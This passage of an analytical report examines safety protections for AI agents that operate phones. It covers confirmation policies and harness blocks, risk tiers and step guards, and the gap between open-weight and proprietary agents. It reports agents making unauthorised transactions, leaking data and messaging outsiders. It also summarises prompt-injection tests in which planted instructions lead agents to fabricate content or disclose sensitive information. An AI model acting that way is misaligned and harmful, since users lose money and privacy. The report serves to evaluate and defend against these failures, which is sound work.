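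A business that builds a product on an open-weight model can add its own filters and checks. In the PhoneBuddy paper, Tang and colleagues leave much of the protection to the harness, which they say has to act as a safety boundary. The safety of a PhoneBuddy agent therefore depends heavily on who deploys it, and a fraudster can leave the checks out.

### Protections on the phone

The most familiar protection is asking the user to confirm before a payment, and OpenAI has tested a similar one. Its testers gave models ambiguous instructions in realistic workplace software, where there were many chances to make mistakes. They ran the models with and without a written policy on when to ask the user.

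| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy (%) | GPT-6 Astra, no policy (%) | GPT-6 Astra, policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The policy prevented about four fifths of the older model's unauthorised transactions, but was much less effective against leaks and messages. For Astra, better training had already achieved most of the improvement. The policy is only an instruction, which the model can fail to follow. A harness that blocks the payment button until the user approves would be harder to bypass, provided it recognises the button.

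An agent that always stops at the checkout could still do other harm, such as forwarding a private email. In *MobileWorldSafety*, planted instructions to disrupt the user's work, fabricate content or disclose sensitive information worked on most agents. Instructions meant to cause financial harm worked markedly less often, except on Gemini 3 Pro.

Warning the model about untrusted content helps somewhat. With a warning in its instructions, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B obeyed 37.0% of the planted instructions it reached, down from 51.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash obeyed 41.5%, down from 57.9%. But Qwen safely completed only two more tasks than before, while the number of tasks in which it resisted the attack and then failed to finish the user's task rose from 2 to 20.

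A more selective approach sorts actions by risk. *PhoneHarness* (2026) divides tasks into those the agent may do directly, those that need confirmation first, and those it must refuse or leave to the user. Its test checks what happened on the phone as well as what the agent wrote, so an agent fails if it asks for confirmation after sending a message. *CORA* (2026) proposes a guard that evaluates each step, and pairs 150 harmful tasks with 150 harmless ones to measure how often a guard interrupts unnecessarily. Users who are interrupted too often may learn to approve everything.

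User approval works only if the user understands what they are approving, a weakness the Gemini attack exploited. Handing control to the user at logins and payments avoids this problem because the user does the step personally. Google and ByteDance don't appear to have published how often their agents hand over control when they should.

Limiting which apps an agent can use would reduce the damage from any failure, since an agent confined to a food delivery app can't forward the user's messages. In tests by Jin and colleagues, adaptive attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 90.8% of tasks that used several apps and 77.8% of tasks that used one. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that limiting an agent to one app makes attacks less likely to succeed. Such limits would also rule out errands that need several apps, which might be the ones people most want an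 agent to do.

### Do open-weight agents follow a few months behind?

One interpretation of the gap is that proprietary systems set the upper limit on what deployed agents can do, and downloadable models reach it some months later. The lags measured on emulators, from about one month to nine, fit this interpretation, as does the longer lag on real phones. If so, companies and regulators would have a useful warning period, in which a provider can see how people misuse a new ability before it spreads to models that nobody can monitor.

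However, MobileAgent 3.5 didn't match Claude Opus 4.6's choices at risky moments, even though it matched it in ordinary phone use. If this pattern is common, people who have used a proprietary agent will overestimate the safety of an open-weight agent that later catches up with it in ordinary use.

The length of the warning that the gap provides is also unreliable, because a single release such as Kimi K3 can remove most of it. What deployed agents can do also depends on app owners, not only on proprietary models, since many owners refuse agents access.

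### Do small models make access limits pointless?

On another reading, cheap specialised training already gives small models comparable control of a phone, so limiting access to the largest models restrains little. PhoneBuddy's fine-tuning was certainly cheap in computing terms. It took 1,115 updates, each on 512 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, or at most 4.7 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

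6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations

A data-centre chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about 100 hours, which would cost roughly $300 at $3 an hour. That figure excludes the original Qwen model, the reinforcement learning and the recordings, which probably cost far more.

The resulting agent isn't comparable on real phones, where it completes only about half of its tasks. BlueLM-GUI is much better evidence of comparable control, but the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* calls collecting data on real phones extremely expensive. BlueLM-GUI's small lead over the proprietary models also comes from its maker's own test. The proprietary models' low attack rates deserve some of the same caution, since the companies that publish them also sell the models.

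Small models depend on large ones too, since Tencent and OpenMobile both used Gemini 3.1 Pro in training. Restricting access to models like Gemini might slow the development of small ones, although Kimi K3 could perhaps now be used instead.

Existing restrictions do little to limit phone control. Anthropic reserves Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers because of what it could do in biology and cybersecurity, but any paying customer can use Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, to operate a screen.

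The second reading is stronger for misuse than for ordinary use, because a fraudster doesn't need a reliable agent. At the success rates in Alibaba's test, and if failures were independent, PhoneBuddy would need 1.9 attempts per success on average and Seed 2.1 Pro would need 1.1. That difference would ruin a consumer product but barely slow a scam in which failed attempts have almost no consequences. Failures matter more when an app's fraud checks block the account, so those checks and the need for phones and verified accounts probably limit large-scale abuse more than access to a particular model does.
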